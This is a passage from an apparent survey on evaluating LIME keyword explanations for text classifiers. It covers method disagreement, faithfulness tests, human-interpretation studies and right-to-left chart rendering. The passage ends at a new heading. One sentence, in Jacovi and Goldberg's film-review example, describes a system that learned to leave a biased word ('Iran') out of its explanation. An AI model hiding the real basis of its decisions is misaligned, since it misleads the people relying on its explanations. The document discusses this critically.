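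Some of this disagreement may be noise, because Lai and colleagues used only 1,000 perturbed texts for LIME, even for Yelp reviews, which averaged 135 tokens. But later work suggests that noise isn't the only cause. Huang and colleagues found that every pair of methods they tried on ChatGPT disagreed strongly, even though the methods scored similarly on faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes such disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods measure effects, and less to differences in their quality.

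Lai and colleagues found that two models' keywords looked more alike when LIME picked them than when the built-in measures did, probably because LIME depends only on what a model predicts. Similar LIME lists are therefore weak evidence that two classifiers work the same way internally. The study also found that two models that agreed on a label did not necessarily share more keywords than two that disagreed.

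### What to do when two methods disagree

When two methods pick different keywords, it helps to rule out trivial causes first. Both methods should explain the same class and the same kind of output, divide the text into the same units, and replace missing words in the same way. A method that uses random samples should be run a few times with different seeds, because two of its runs may differ as much as the two methods do.

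If the disagreement remains, the user can run the classifier on every combination of the disputed words, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Two words need four queries: both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. For "not" and "good", these queries show that "good" helps without "not" and hurts slightly with it. Four words need 16 queries, still far fewer than one LIME explanation needs. Repeating the queries with some of the other words removed shows whether the pattern depends on the rest of the text.

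When one of the lists is the model's own report of its keywords, the choice of which words to keep has to be based on the results of these queries. If removing a named word changes nothing, either alone or together with the other named words, that word should not be given as a reason for the label.

If two measured lists both pass this check, the choice depends on what the reader wants to know. One-word removal shows the effect of an edit, Shapley values account for the full score, and Anchors gives a rule that keeps the label the same. LIME remains a reasonable choice for a general picture when the classifier is a black box and the text is too long for exact calculations. Picking the list that looks more sensible would favour plausibility over faithfulness. Averaging the lists is no better. In the example, the average weight of "good" over the three methods is about +0.05, which makes the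 word look almost irrelevant, although it can raise the probability by 0.4 or lower it by 0.1. In a case like this, it is better to replace the single number with a statement that "good" counts in favour of the film unless "not" is also present.

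## Testing whether the keywords reflect the classifier

Two methods that agree on the keywords may share a fault, so a keyword list has to be tested against the classifier itself. LIME uses 5,000 queries to produce the list, and most of the tests below need no more than a few hundred extra.

### The surrogate's fit

The quickest check uses the *R*² that the LIME package returns. It compares the surrogate's errors with those of a cruder guess that gives every perturbed text the same probability:

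*R*² = 1 − [ Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² ] / [ Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *f̄*)² ]

Here *f̄* is the classifier's average output, weighted by closeness. An *R*² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting that average.

*R*² measures error relative to how much the classifier's outputs vary, so it does not show how large the errors are. If the outputs range from 0 to 1, an *R*² of 0.9 can leave a typical error of 0.16. If they stay between 0.97 and 0.99, *R*² may be close to 0 even though no error exceeds 0.02. The low *R*² then only means that deleting words barely changes the output. The square root of the weighted average squared error gives the typical error, so it is worth calculating too. For "not good film", the typical error is 0.10, while the error on the original text is 0.17.

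*R*² also overstates how well the surrogate fits when there are few perturbed texts, because LIME calculates it on the same texts it used to fit the weights. With 100 words and 100 perturbed texts, a surrogate can match the outputs almost perfectly whatever the classifier does. Querying the classifier on a few hundred new perturbed texts and calculating the error on those avoids this problem.

A poor fit is a good reason to discard the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest also using the fit to choose between kinds of surrogate, so a user could try a small decision tree where a linear formula fits poorly. A good fit shows that the weights summarise the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts, but most of those are fragments, so the weights may still not describe the original text well.

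### When a close fit misleads

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, show how much these two things can differ. They used 16 tables of records, such as credit applications and house prices, but no text, and turned each record into a row of yes/no features. They trained a neural network on each table and explained its output for ten records per table, 160 in total. LIME and the methods they propose each used 5,000 altered copies of the record and could give weights to up to five features. The proposed methods also had to make the surrogate match the network's output on the original record exactly.

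They measured two kinds of error. The *fidelity error* is the average squared gap between surrogate and network over the altered copies, so it resembles what *R*² measures. The *relevance error* covers only the copies to which the surrogate gives the same value as it gives the original. For a classifier, it is the share of those copies that the network labels differently from the original. Fitted weights seldom cancel out exactly, so these should nearly always be the copies that keep the chosen features and change only the others. The relevance error is then one minus the precision used in Anchors.

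On the Nomao table, LIME had a lower fidelity error (0.190) than an optimisation program that searched for the best five weights under the extra condition (0.227). But LIME's relevance error was 0.405, against 0.225 for the program, so the network changed its label on about 40% of the copies that LIME's surrogate did not distinguish from the original. LIME's relevance error was higher than the program's on 15 of the 16 tables and equal on the other. However, the median ratio was only 1.3, and with ten records per table, the results could vary a lot by chance.

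LIME's surrogate did not match the network's output on the original record in any of the 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1 on a scale where the labels are −1 and +1, which normally puts it on the side of the wrong label. On the four tables where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 copies than their methods had with 100.

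These differences may be larger or smaller for text. The copies came from flipping each feature independently, which can produce impossible records, such as a house in two age bands at once. But anyone can run the same kind of test on a keyword list by keeping the keywords in place, removing other words at random in a few hundred copies of the text, and counting how often the label changes.

"Not good film" passes this test if the keywords are "not" and "good", because the classifier outputs 0.2 with or without "film". However, the surrogate predicts 0.37 for the original text. A surrogate can therefore pick the right words and still get the probability wrong, so the keywords and the probability need separate checks.

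### Recovering words that are known to matter

If a classifier is simple enough to read, researchers can see which words it used and compare them with LIME's keywords. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with two collections of product reviews, one for books and one for DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 reviews from each collection and restricted them so that no prediction used more than ten words. For each of 400 other reviews per collection, they used LIME to pick ten keywords and calculated recall, the share of the words the classifier had used that appeared in LIME's list.

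Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both collections. Ten words drawn at random from a review with 100 distinct words would have a recall of 10%, so this is a strong result. To get it, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 perturbed texts per explanation, three times the package's default, and tuned the settings by cross-validation.

Recall doesn't penalise wrong keywords. If a decision tree used four words in a review, recall could be 100% even though at least six of LIME's ten keywords played no part in the prediction. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights have the right size or sign.

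These classifiers were also easier for LIME to explain than a modern network. They ignored word order, so the few words left after LIME deleted the rest were a normal input for them. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a curve that turns it into a probability, so it has nearly the same form as LIME's surrogate. A network like BERT processes every token, and how it represents each one depends on the others, so there is no list of ten true words from which to calculate recall.

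The test is still useful for checking a setup. Before explaining a network, someone can train a small logistic regression on the same texts and run LIME on it with the same settings. If LIME misses the words that contribute most to the regression's predictions, something in the setup is wrong, perhaps the sample size or the class being explained, and LIME's lists for the network should not be trusted either.

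Someone who can retrain the network can also test LIME by planting a word. They add a made-up token to many training texts of one class, retrain, and confirm that the token changes the label of new texts. LIME should then list the token among its keywords. Success would show that LIME can find one strong signal in this network, but not that it can distinguish weak signals spread over many words.

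### Removing the keywords, or everything else

The two standard measures for classifiers that nobody can read come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that combines language datasets with words or passages that human annotators marked as the reason for each label. With *f* as the probability of the predicted class, the measures are

comprehensiveness = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the keywords)

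sufficiency = *f*(full text) − *f*(keywords only)

Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.90. Removing the keywords lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only the keywords lowers it to 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Tables of results are easy to misread because good keywords have high comprehensiveness but *low* sufficiency.

The two scores are most informative together:

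| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the keywords carry most of the evidence |
| low | low | the keywords are enough, but other words would do as well |
| high | high | the classifier needs the keywords together with other words |
| low | high | the list has missed the evidence, or many words share it |

The test should use only keywords with positive weights for the predicted class, because removing a word that counts against the class raises its probability and offsets part of the fall caused by removing the others. El Kacemi and colleagues measure the size of each change but ignore its direction, so a list can score well on comprehensiveness because removing it made the classifier more confident. Recording whether the probability rose or fell avoids this problem.

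A score also needs a baseline. The simplest is to remove the same number of randomly chosen words, perhaps a hundred times, and average the fall in probability. Suppose removing the keywords lowers the probability by 0.55. If removing random words lowers it by only 0.05 on average, that is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the keywords. But if the average is 0.50, the classifier is about as sensitive to losing other words, and the result is little evidence that the keywords matter more.

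#### Redundant words

Deleting keywords one at a time is an unreliable test when any one of several words is enough to produce the prediction, as with "terrible" and "awful" in the earlier review. Suppose the classifier gives that review a 0.95 probability of being negative if at least one of the two words is present and 0.30 if neither is. Deleting either word alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so a one-at-a-time test would count both as irrelevant. Deleting them together lowers it to 0.30, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.65.

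A list containing only "terrible" and a list containing only the irrelevant word "plot" both have a comprehensiveness of 0, but their sufficiency differs. It is 0 for "terrible", which keeps the probability at 0.95 by itself, and 0.65 for "plot".

Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same problem in their recovery test. One of the methods they compared with LIME removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. This method did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions, because changing a single word often had no effect on a tree's output.

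#### A legal classifier

El Kacemi and colleagues' study of human-rights judgments shows how hard these scores can be to interpret without a baseline. They tested KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, not LIME. For 200 judgments, they kept the top 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens and replaced the others with the mask token. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so they kept about 5, 26 or 51 in a long judgment. The table shows average sufficiency over five training runs, with and without the penalty on stereotyped associations.

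| Tokens kept | SHAP, no penalty | SHAP, penalty | Integrated gradients, no penalty | Integrated gradients, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

The penalty made sufficiency worse in every row for both methods, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. KernelSHAP used only 128 perturbed texts, fewer than the number of tokens in a long judgment, so its weights must be noisy. But noise is unlikely to explain the result, because sufficiency also got worse for integrated gradients, which does not rely on such sampling.

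However, keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference without the penalty and made sufficiency worse with it. This is strange, because restoring more of a text should normally bring the output closer to the original. Part of the score may therefore reflect how the classifier handles text that is mostly masks. El Kacemi and colleagues leave the question of whether the classifier's reasoning changed to future work with other measures. Scoring a random selection of tokens in the same way would have helped show how much of the 0.13 was due to the choice of words.

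### Deletion curves

Comprehensiveness depends on how many keywords are in the list. A deletion curve avoids choosing a number by removing the words one after another, in order of weight, and recording the probability each time. The words stay out once removed, so unlike a one-at-a-time test, this also catches redundant pairs. Here are two curves for a text of five words:

| Words deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
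|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weakest first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

This is the text from the earlier example if the two strongest words are the keywords. Deleting those two words leaves a score of 0.35, and deleting the other three leaves 0.80, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one point of a curve.

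The usual summary is the area under the curve divided by the number of words. It is 0.43 when the strongest words are deleted first, where smaller is better, and 0.75 when the weakest are deleted first, where larger is better. The lower row, read from right to left, is an *insertion curve*, which starts from an empty text and adds the strongest words first.

Areas can only be compared when the classifier and the texts are the same. A classifier that loses confidence after any deletion will produce small areas for every method, even when the words are deleted in random order.

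### LIME's scores on film reviews and news stories

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of weighting words on IMDB film reviews and AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four classes. The classifiers were an LSTM and a plain Transformer, the type of network that underlies BERT. Neither was a current language model.

They used ten measures of faithfulness, all based on removing words. Four compare the weights of the removed words with the effect of removing them: faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, infidelity and monotonicity correlation. The other six summarise curves like those above: deletion, insertion, positive perturbation, negative perturbation, region perturbation and iterative removal of features.

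LIME had the worst average rank of the nine methods across the ten measures on film reviews, at 7.7 with the LSTM and 6.8 with the Transformer. On news stories it ranked near the middle, averaging 4.6 and 4.5 respectively. Its faithfulness correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.02 for both film-review classifiers and 0.06 for the LSTM on news stories.

These ranks are almost no use for judging LIME, because it had only ten perturbed texts per explanation, which is too few to determine the weights of a hundred or more words. One-word removal, however, made one query for every token.

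The individual scores do reveal something about the measures:

| Texts and classifier | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, one-word removal | Insertion, LIME | Insertion, one-word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.551 | 0.169 | 0.890 | 0.832 |
| Film reviews, Transformer | 0.638 | 0.210 | 0.817 | 0.760 |
| News stories, LSTM | 0.284 | 0.122 | 0.908 | 0.882 |

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. LIME was far behind one-word removal on deletion but ahead of it on insertion, where it came second of the nine methods in all three rows. On film reviews, the only method with a better insertion score was KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, had only ten perturbed texts. It seems unlikely that the two methods with the least information about the classifier found the best words to insert. The comparison did not include a baseline that ranked words at random, so we can't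 tell whether a high insertion score was hard to get.

### Fitting on deletions and testing by deletions

The main objection to all of these scores is that they are circular. LIME learns its weights by deleting words, and the scores test those weights by deleting words too. A good result might show only that LIME has correctly described how the classifier reacts to deletions.

A deletion test can miss a fault that it shares with LIME. Suppose a network was trained only on complete sentences, and its confidence drops whenever the final full stop is missing. LIME will give the full stop a high weight, and a deletion test will confirm it. But every ordinary text has a full stop, whatever its class, so the full stop cannot explain why one review is negative and another positive.

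The objection is strongest when researchers use deletion scores to rank methods, because a method then benefits from resembling the test. *DeepFaith* is an extreme case. It proposes a neural network, also called DeepFaith, that produces the weights. Guo and colleagues trained the network partly on example explanations filtered with the ten measures, and partly to make its weights correlate with the effects of removing words. They then scored it with the same ten measures, and it had the best average rank on film reviews. On news stories it tied for first with one-word removal, which needs no training and carries out the operation that the test measures.

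Guo and colleagues defend this approach with a proof that one set of weights would be optimal on all ten measures. But the proof assumes that some set of weights puts the effects of all possible deletions in the right order, and redundant words can make that impossible. Suppose that, in the review with "terrible" and "awful", deleting "plot" lowers the probability by 0.01 while deleting "awful" alone has no effect. Then "plot" must have a higher weight than "awful". But deleting "terrible" and "awful" together has a much larger effect than deleting "terrible" and "plot", so "awful" must have the higher weight, and no set of weights can meet both conditions.

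There are good replies to the objection when the aim is to check one keyword list. One is that LIME can fail the test. Its weights are averages over thousands of perturbed texts, and it has almost certainly never run the classifier on the text used in the test. For a text of 100 distinct words, the chance that a given perturbation removes six particular words and no others is about one in 120 billion. In "not good film", LIME gives "good" a positive weight, but deleting the word raises the probability, so a deletion test would detect the mismatch.

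Whether the test is circular also depends on what the list is supposed to show. Deleting the words is the most direct way to test a claim that the probability will fall without them. The circularity objection applies when the claim is about how the classifier handles ordinary, complete texts.

In that case the user can test the list with a different operation from the one LIME used. If LIME was fitted on deletions, the user could replace the keywords with mask tokens, or rewrite the sentence by hand so that "a terrible plot" becomes "a simple plot". In the example of the full stop, replacing it with an exclamation mark would leave a complete sentence, and the effect should largely disappear. The recovery test avoids the problem because the right answer comes from the classifier's formula, but it only works for classifiers with a formula that people can read.

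### Why human rationales cannot settle the matter

Human rationales do not solve this circularity, even though they do not come from deleting words. *ERASER* provides them for all of its datasets, so a keyword list's overlap with them is easy to calculate. But that overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because the rationale for a text stays the same whichever classifier is run on it.

Two classifiers might both label a newsgroup message as atheist, one relying on words about religion and the other on "Posting" and "Host". A faithful method has to return a different list for each, so at least one list will disagree with the rationale. A program that highlights every word in a dictionary of religious terms could agree with the rationale both times without querying either classifier.

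Overlap between the keywords and the human rationale, the words that annotators marked, is evidence of faithfulness only if we already have good reason to think the classifier uses the same words as people do. We can check this by deleting the marked words, which measures the rationale's comprehensiveness for this classifier, and separately deleting everything else, which measures its sufficiency. If the probability stays at 0.90 without the marked words and drops to 0.50 when only they remain, the classifier is relying on something else. There is then reason to doubt that a keyword list closely matching the rationale is faithful.

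## Why an important keyword can puzzle a reader

Some classifiers of product reviews treat the word "problems" as evidence that a review is positive. A keyword list that shows this may be faithful to the classifier, but most readers will take it for a mistake. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) traced the pattern to the reviews, where satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems".

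The keyword "problems" is unintuitive. It does predict a class, but readers would not connect it with that class, or would connect it with the opposite one. Other keywords are puzzling because the classifier has learned something useless, LIME has produced a misleading weight, or the word is garbled in the chart. These causes can look the same to a reader, but they need different fixes.

| Cause | Example | What needs attention |
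|---|---|---|
| Spurious keyword | "Posting" counts as evidence of atheism | the classifier and its training texts |
| Real but unobvious pattern | "fit" counts as evidence of a complaint | what the reader knows about the texts |
| Lost context | "problems" appears without "no more" | the words on display, and sometimes the classifier |
| Unfaithful explanation | "film" gets a weight although the classifier ignores it | LIME's settings or the choice of method |
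| Display fault | an Arabic word appears with its letters reversed | the chart |

### Real patterns that are hard to guess

In reviews of car products, Qu and colleagues found that the word "fit" predicts a complaint. Their explanation is that customers expect a part to fit, so they mention it mainly when it doesn't. With "minutes", a reader can't tell from the word's meaning alone whether it predicts praise or complaints. It predicts praise for car products, because customers are pleased when something installs in minutes, but complaints for pet products, because toys and leads break within minutes.

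In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), classifiers separated 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from 800 fake ones, which paid workers had written by imagining a stay. The word "Chicago" was strongly associated with the fakes, a pattern that is even harder to guess. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a visit tend to name the city, while real guests tend to name particular places.

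Whether "Chicago" is a real pattern or a spurious keyword depends on where someone uses the classifier. The classifier should work on new reviews collected in the same way. But "Chicago" would rarely appear in reviews of Boston hotels, and nothing in the training texts would have taught the classifier to treat "Boston" the same way. The habit of naming the city might well carry over to Boston reviews, but the classifier has learned only the word "Chicago". "Posting" reflects no such habit, so background information would not make it a good reason.

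Qu and colleagues set out to study only real patterns, and required their words to work on test data as well as training data. Spurious patterns can still meet that requirement. "Posting" would have met it, because the newsgroup test messages had the same headers as the training messages.

### Context lost by the list or by the classifier

The keyword "problems" makes sense once the reader sees "no more" in front of it. The right fix depends on where those words were dropped.

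If the classifier reads whole sentences, as BERT does, a keyword loses its context only when it is put in the list. Printing the phrase or sentence around each keyword is enough to restore that context, and this is easy because the text is already available.

The classifiers in Qu and colleagues' study themselves lacked context, because they used single words and discarded stop words, the very common words that many programs remove before training. Lists of stop words usually include "no" and "not", so "no problems" and "problems" would have been the same input to the classifier. Such a classifier counts "problems" in the product's favour even in a review that begins "I have had problems since the first week". A reader is right to object to the keyword there, because it is a poor reason in that review, even if it works well on average.

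Printing "no more problems" beside the weight would explain where the pattern came from, but it would also suggest that the classifier had used the whole phrase. It would be better to retrain the classifier on pairs of words as well as single words, and to keep "no" and "not".

A user can distinguish these cases by giving the classifier the same sentence with and without "no" and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities are identical, the classifier is not using the word, and adding context to the list would mislead the reader.

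### What helped readers in the "problems" study

Qu and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier for each of five categories of Amazon product reviews: cars, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. Each training set had 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. All five classifiers had an F-score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 further reviews. From each classifier they took the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest.

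#### Finding the puzzling words automatically

BART, a language model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another, was used to predict which words would puzzle people. It gave the probability that a given word is positive in reviews of a given kind of product. A value near 1 means the word sounds like praise, near 0 like a complaint, and near 0.5 like neither. A word is paradoxical if the classifier's treatment of it differs strongly from BART's estimate, as it does for "problems".

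The study's 300 participants checked these estimates on 600 words, with five people judging each word. "Positive" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "negative" as 0. A word that three people called positive, one was unsure about and one called negative scored 3.5/5 = 0.7. The correlation between these scores and BART's estimates was 0.91.

That is a very good result for a method that needs no human judges, though the correlation is probably higher than it would be on random words. Qu and colleagues chose the 600 words to cover the whole range from intuitive to unintuitive, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. BART's estimate also doesn't distinguish real patterns from spurious ones. It can identify a keyword that needs an explanation, but it doesn't indicate what the explanation is.

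#### Comparing the explanations

In the main part of the study, each participant saw four puzzling words, two that predicted praise and two that predicted complaints. Fifty people got no help. The others, also in groups of 50, saw one of the following:

- a pie chart of how the training reviews containing the word divided between praise and complaints
- 25 favourable and 25 unfavourable reviews containing the word
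- common phrases containing the word, up to five for each direction, with three sample reviews for each phrase
- the pie chart and the reviews
- the pie chart and the phrases

A program found the phrases by searching the training reviews. It started from the puzzling word, added up to five neighbouring words on each side, and kept the shortest phrase for which BART's probability of the right sentiment was above 0.8. It then chose phrases that were frequent and not similar in meaning.

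Participants first used a slider with no midpoint to say whether the word was positive or negative. Then they listed situations in which someone would use the word that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Although participants did not know it, the correct answer to the last question was always yes, because Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse.

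Without help, they got the direction right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They got the direction right and also accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. The table shows which kinds of help made a statistically significant improvement.

| Help | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
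| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

Only the pie chart and the phrases together improved all three measures. The phrases alone came close to a significant improvement on the middle measure (*p* = 0.056), so the "no" there is weak evidence that they don't help.

People who saw only the pie chart judged the words better than people with no help, but they did not rate their understanding, the helpfulness of the tool or their trust in the system any higher. Those ratings rose when reviews or phrases accompanied the chart. No kind of help made participants more confident in their answers.

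The pie chart worked so well on the first question because anyone who can read it can copy the answer. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can lead people to accept a keyword without understanding why it works. Their study included no bad keywords, so a tool that led everyone to say yes would have had a perfect score, and the results cannot show whether the help would also stop people from accepting a bad keyword.

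The chart can even suggest the opposite of a word's effect on the classifier. It shows how often the word appears in each class, while the classifier's coefficient reflects what the word adds to the evidence from all the other words. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "problems", and 600 are complaints. If nearly all of the 600 also contain "refund" or "broken", the classifier can recognise the complaints from those words. In the remaining reviews, "problems" is mostly a sign of praise, so its coefficient may be positive although the chart is 60% negative. A reader who saw only the chart would be more puzzled than before.

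The search keeps only phrases that BART rates as likely, so it might find a few sensible ones even for a spurious word. Showing how many reviews contain each phrase, as the combined version did, makes it easier to notice when a convincing phrase is too rare to explain the word's weight.

Participants often gave good reasons. They listed 3,447 situations, of which 3,030 were concrete examples and 56 dealt with why a customer would mention something at all. One participant wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", which is close to the researchers' explanation of "fit".

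#### How far the results apply to LIME

The words in this study came from the coefficients of a whole classifier, not from LIME explanations of single reviews. For a logistic regression on single words, LIME would normally give these words the same signs as the coefficients. But someone reading a LIME explanation usually has the text as well, while participants without help saw only a word, so those participants may have been more puzzled than LIME's readers would be.

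The study also can't show how common unintuitive keywords are, because Qu and colleagues picked words that they expected to puzzle people. They found 40 such words among the 400 strongest in each category, so the share there is at least 10%, though this includes words that merely sound neutral. The share in a typical keyword list could be higher or lower.

Logistic regression is an older and much simpler classifier than the language models now in use, and Qu and colleagues leave open whether their tools would work for more complex models. The pie chart and the phrases are both made from labelled training texts, which someone using a commercial language model as a classifier may not have.

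### How readers fill in a missing reason

When people see marked words, they tend to assume that someone marked them for a purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, a term from research on how people explain each other's behaviour. They cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. Someone who underlined "problems" to justify a favourable verdict would seem confused, so the classifier does too. But nobody chose "problems" as a justification, and its weight only measures how the classifier's output changes with the word.

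This part of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on readers. In one part of a study by Lai and colleagues, 16 engineering graduate students thought aloud while learning to spot fake hotel reviews. The twelve who saw example reviews with the classifier's keywords highlighted were all confused about why those words indicated a fake or genuine review, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember.

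Seven of the twelve participants memorised words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another participant had a theory about length, reasoning that nobody would spend the time to write more than five lines.

Eight students received written guidelines, and some of them also saw the examples. All eight remembered and used a couple of the guidelines. One guideline was that fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. A rule like this explains why "husband" suggests a fake review and connects it with other keywords, which may make them easier to remember. However, the guidelines came from published research on the same reviews, and nobody has done such research for most classifiers.

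#### Misjudging the size of a weight

Readers can also misjudge a keyword's importance, even when the display shows it directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words in 150 short review sentences with random intensities and asked 50 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. Since the intensities were random, the ratings should have depended only on the colour.

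Colour had by far the strongest effect, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. If readers generally discount keywords that make no sense to them, they will underrate the ones that most need investigating.

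Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with a fact-checking task, and again in English with weights from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentiment disappeared in the third study, and they did not test it in German. Showing the weights as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length but left most of the other effects.

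Qu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people invent wrong reasons for highlighted words, but it collected ratings and optional comments, not reasons. The think-aloud sessions are better evidence for that claim, though they involved only a dozen people.

How important a highlighted word seems also depends on the words next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test with 100 crowd workers and sentences from Wikipedia. When two words formed a common phrase, such as "New York", the colour of "New" could pull the importance rating of "York" towards it. When the words were unrelated, a strongly coloured neighbour could make a word seem less important by contrast.

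With random colours, the word on the left affected how important a word seemed, but with SHAP weights the word on the right did. Jacovi and colleagues present their results only as proof that such effects exist, and question whether explanations should show weights word by word. For keyword lists, a reasonable precaution is to print the weights as numbers or bars and to treat a fixed phrase such as "New York" as one unit, both in the display and when LIME removes words.

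### When the chart garbles the words

Sometimes a reader can't understand a keyword because it is not legible. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examines LIME and SHAP charts for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which people read from right to left. The weights are correct, but Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts, may draw the letters of a label in reverse order. In Arabic scripts, it may also draw letters separately when they should join. The layout is also a problem because the bars still run from left to right.

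Zia and Malik drew 200 keywords per language with Matplotlib, using both its default output and a common workaround in which a program joins and reorders the letters first. They then had a text-recognition program read the keywords and measured its character error rate. This is the number of corrections needed to recover the word, divided by its length, so 0 is perfect.

| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
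|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely repairs the default output but breaks the workaround, because it reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. Charts that were correct before the update can therefore become unreadable, with no error message. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition program, which made about as many mistakes on correctly drawn reference labels.

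No people took part in the test. A Hebrew reader may well decipher a word with its letters reversed, although the program counts nearly every letter as wrong. This seems less likely for Urdu, because the letters lose their shapes as well as their order.

Zia and Malik's package, SHAP-RTL, draws the labels correctly under both versions but does not change the direction of the bars. It draws the labels as images, so screen readers cannot read them. The package can also use a language model to write a short account of why each keyword mattered. These accounts need caution because the model receives the text, the label and the weights but not the training texts. It can write a plausible story about "problems" but cannot find out where the pattern came from. Zia and Malik did not evaluate these accounts and do not treat them as evidence about the classifier.

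### What to do with a puzzling keyword

The easiest checks come first, because searching the training texts for a word's meaning is pointless if the chart has garbled the word.

1. Print the keywords and weights as plain text, and confirm which class a positive weight supports.
2. Check the weight itself, with several random seeds and a few deletion tests. If the sign changes between runs or the deletions have no effect, the weight needs no interpretation, only a better explanation.
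3. Read every sentence in which the word occurs. If a neighbouring word seems to account for the weight, change that neighbour and query the classifier again, as with "no problems" and "problems".
4. Count how often the word occurs in each class of the training texts, and read perhaps 25 examples from each. Group them by phrase, with a count for each group.
5. Repeat the count on labelled texts from the place where the classifier will be used. A pattern that holds there deserves a short note for the reader. If it disappears, the keyword is spurious, and the classifier needs different training data or a narrower use.

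An outside auditor may have no access to the training texts. The auditor can still use labelled texts from another source to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere, but not to find out how the classifier learned it. It is then better to mark the reason as unknown than to guess, because readers already make their own guesses.

Leaving such words out would make the explanation look much better but useless for finding faults. A program could easily use BART's estimates to drop every keyword that sounds wrong for its class, but this filter would remove "Posting" along with "problems".

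In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the harm, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The system labels the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would change the label. But the explanation shows only "disappointed", so the reader sees an innocent misreading of one word and learns nothing about the bias. In this example the system learned to leave the embarrassing word out of its explanation, but a developer who deleted "Iran" from a LIME list would mislead the reader in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg consider pursuing plausible explanations an ethical issue because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

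An explanation should therefore keep a puzzling keyword in the list, with its weight unchanged, and add a note saying why it is there. For "problems", the note might read, "This word counts as praise because many satisfied customers write 'no problems' and this classifier ignores the word 'no'."

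## Testing whether people can use the keywords

Asking readers whether a note on a puzzling keyword helps them can give misleading answers. They may do better without noticing, as readers who saw the pie chart did in the "problems" study, or they may like an explanation that teaches them nothing.

Researchers test what people can do with an explanation, usually by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the classifier's output. If keywords show how a classifier works, people who have seen them should predict its output better than people who haven't.

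| Design | What participants do | What success shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | guess the classifier's label for a text from its keywords | the keywords point to the label | the highlights can give away the answer |
| New texts | study explained examples, then guess labels for other texts | they learned something that carries over | a few examples may be too few to learn from |
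| Edits | predict the effect of a change, or make a change that lowers the classifier's confidence | they know which words matter | the edited text may be unnatural |
| Rating | say how clear or satisfying the explanation is | they like it | liking may have no connection with use |

The human studies below date from 2018 to 2024, and none of them used a classifier more recent than BERT.

### Guessing the label from highlighted words

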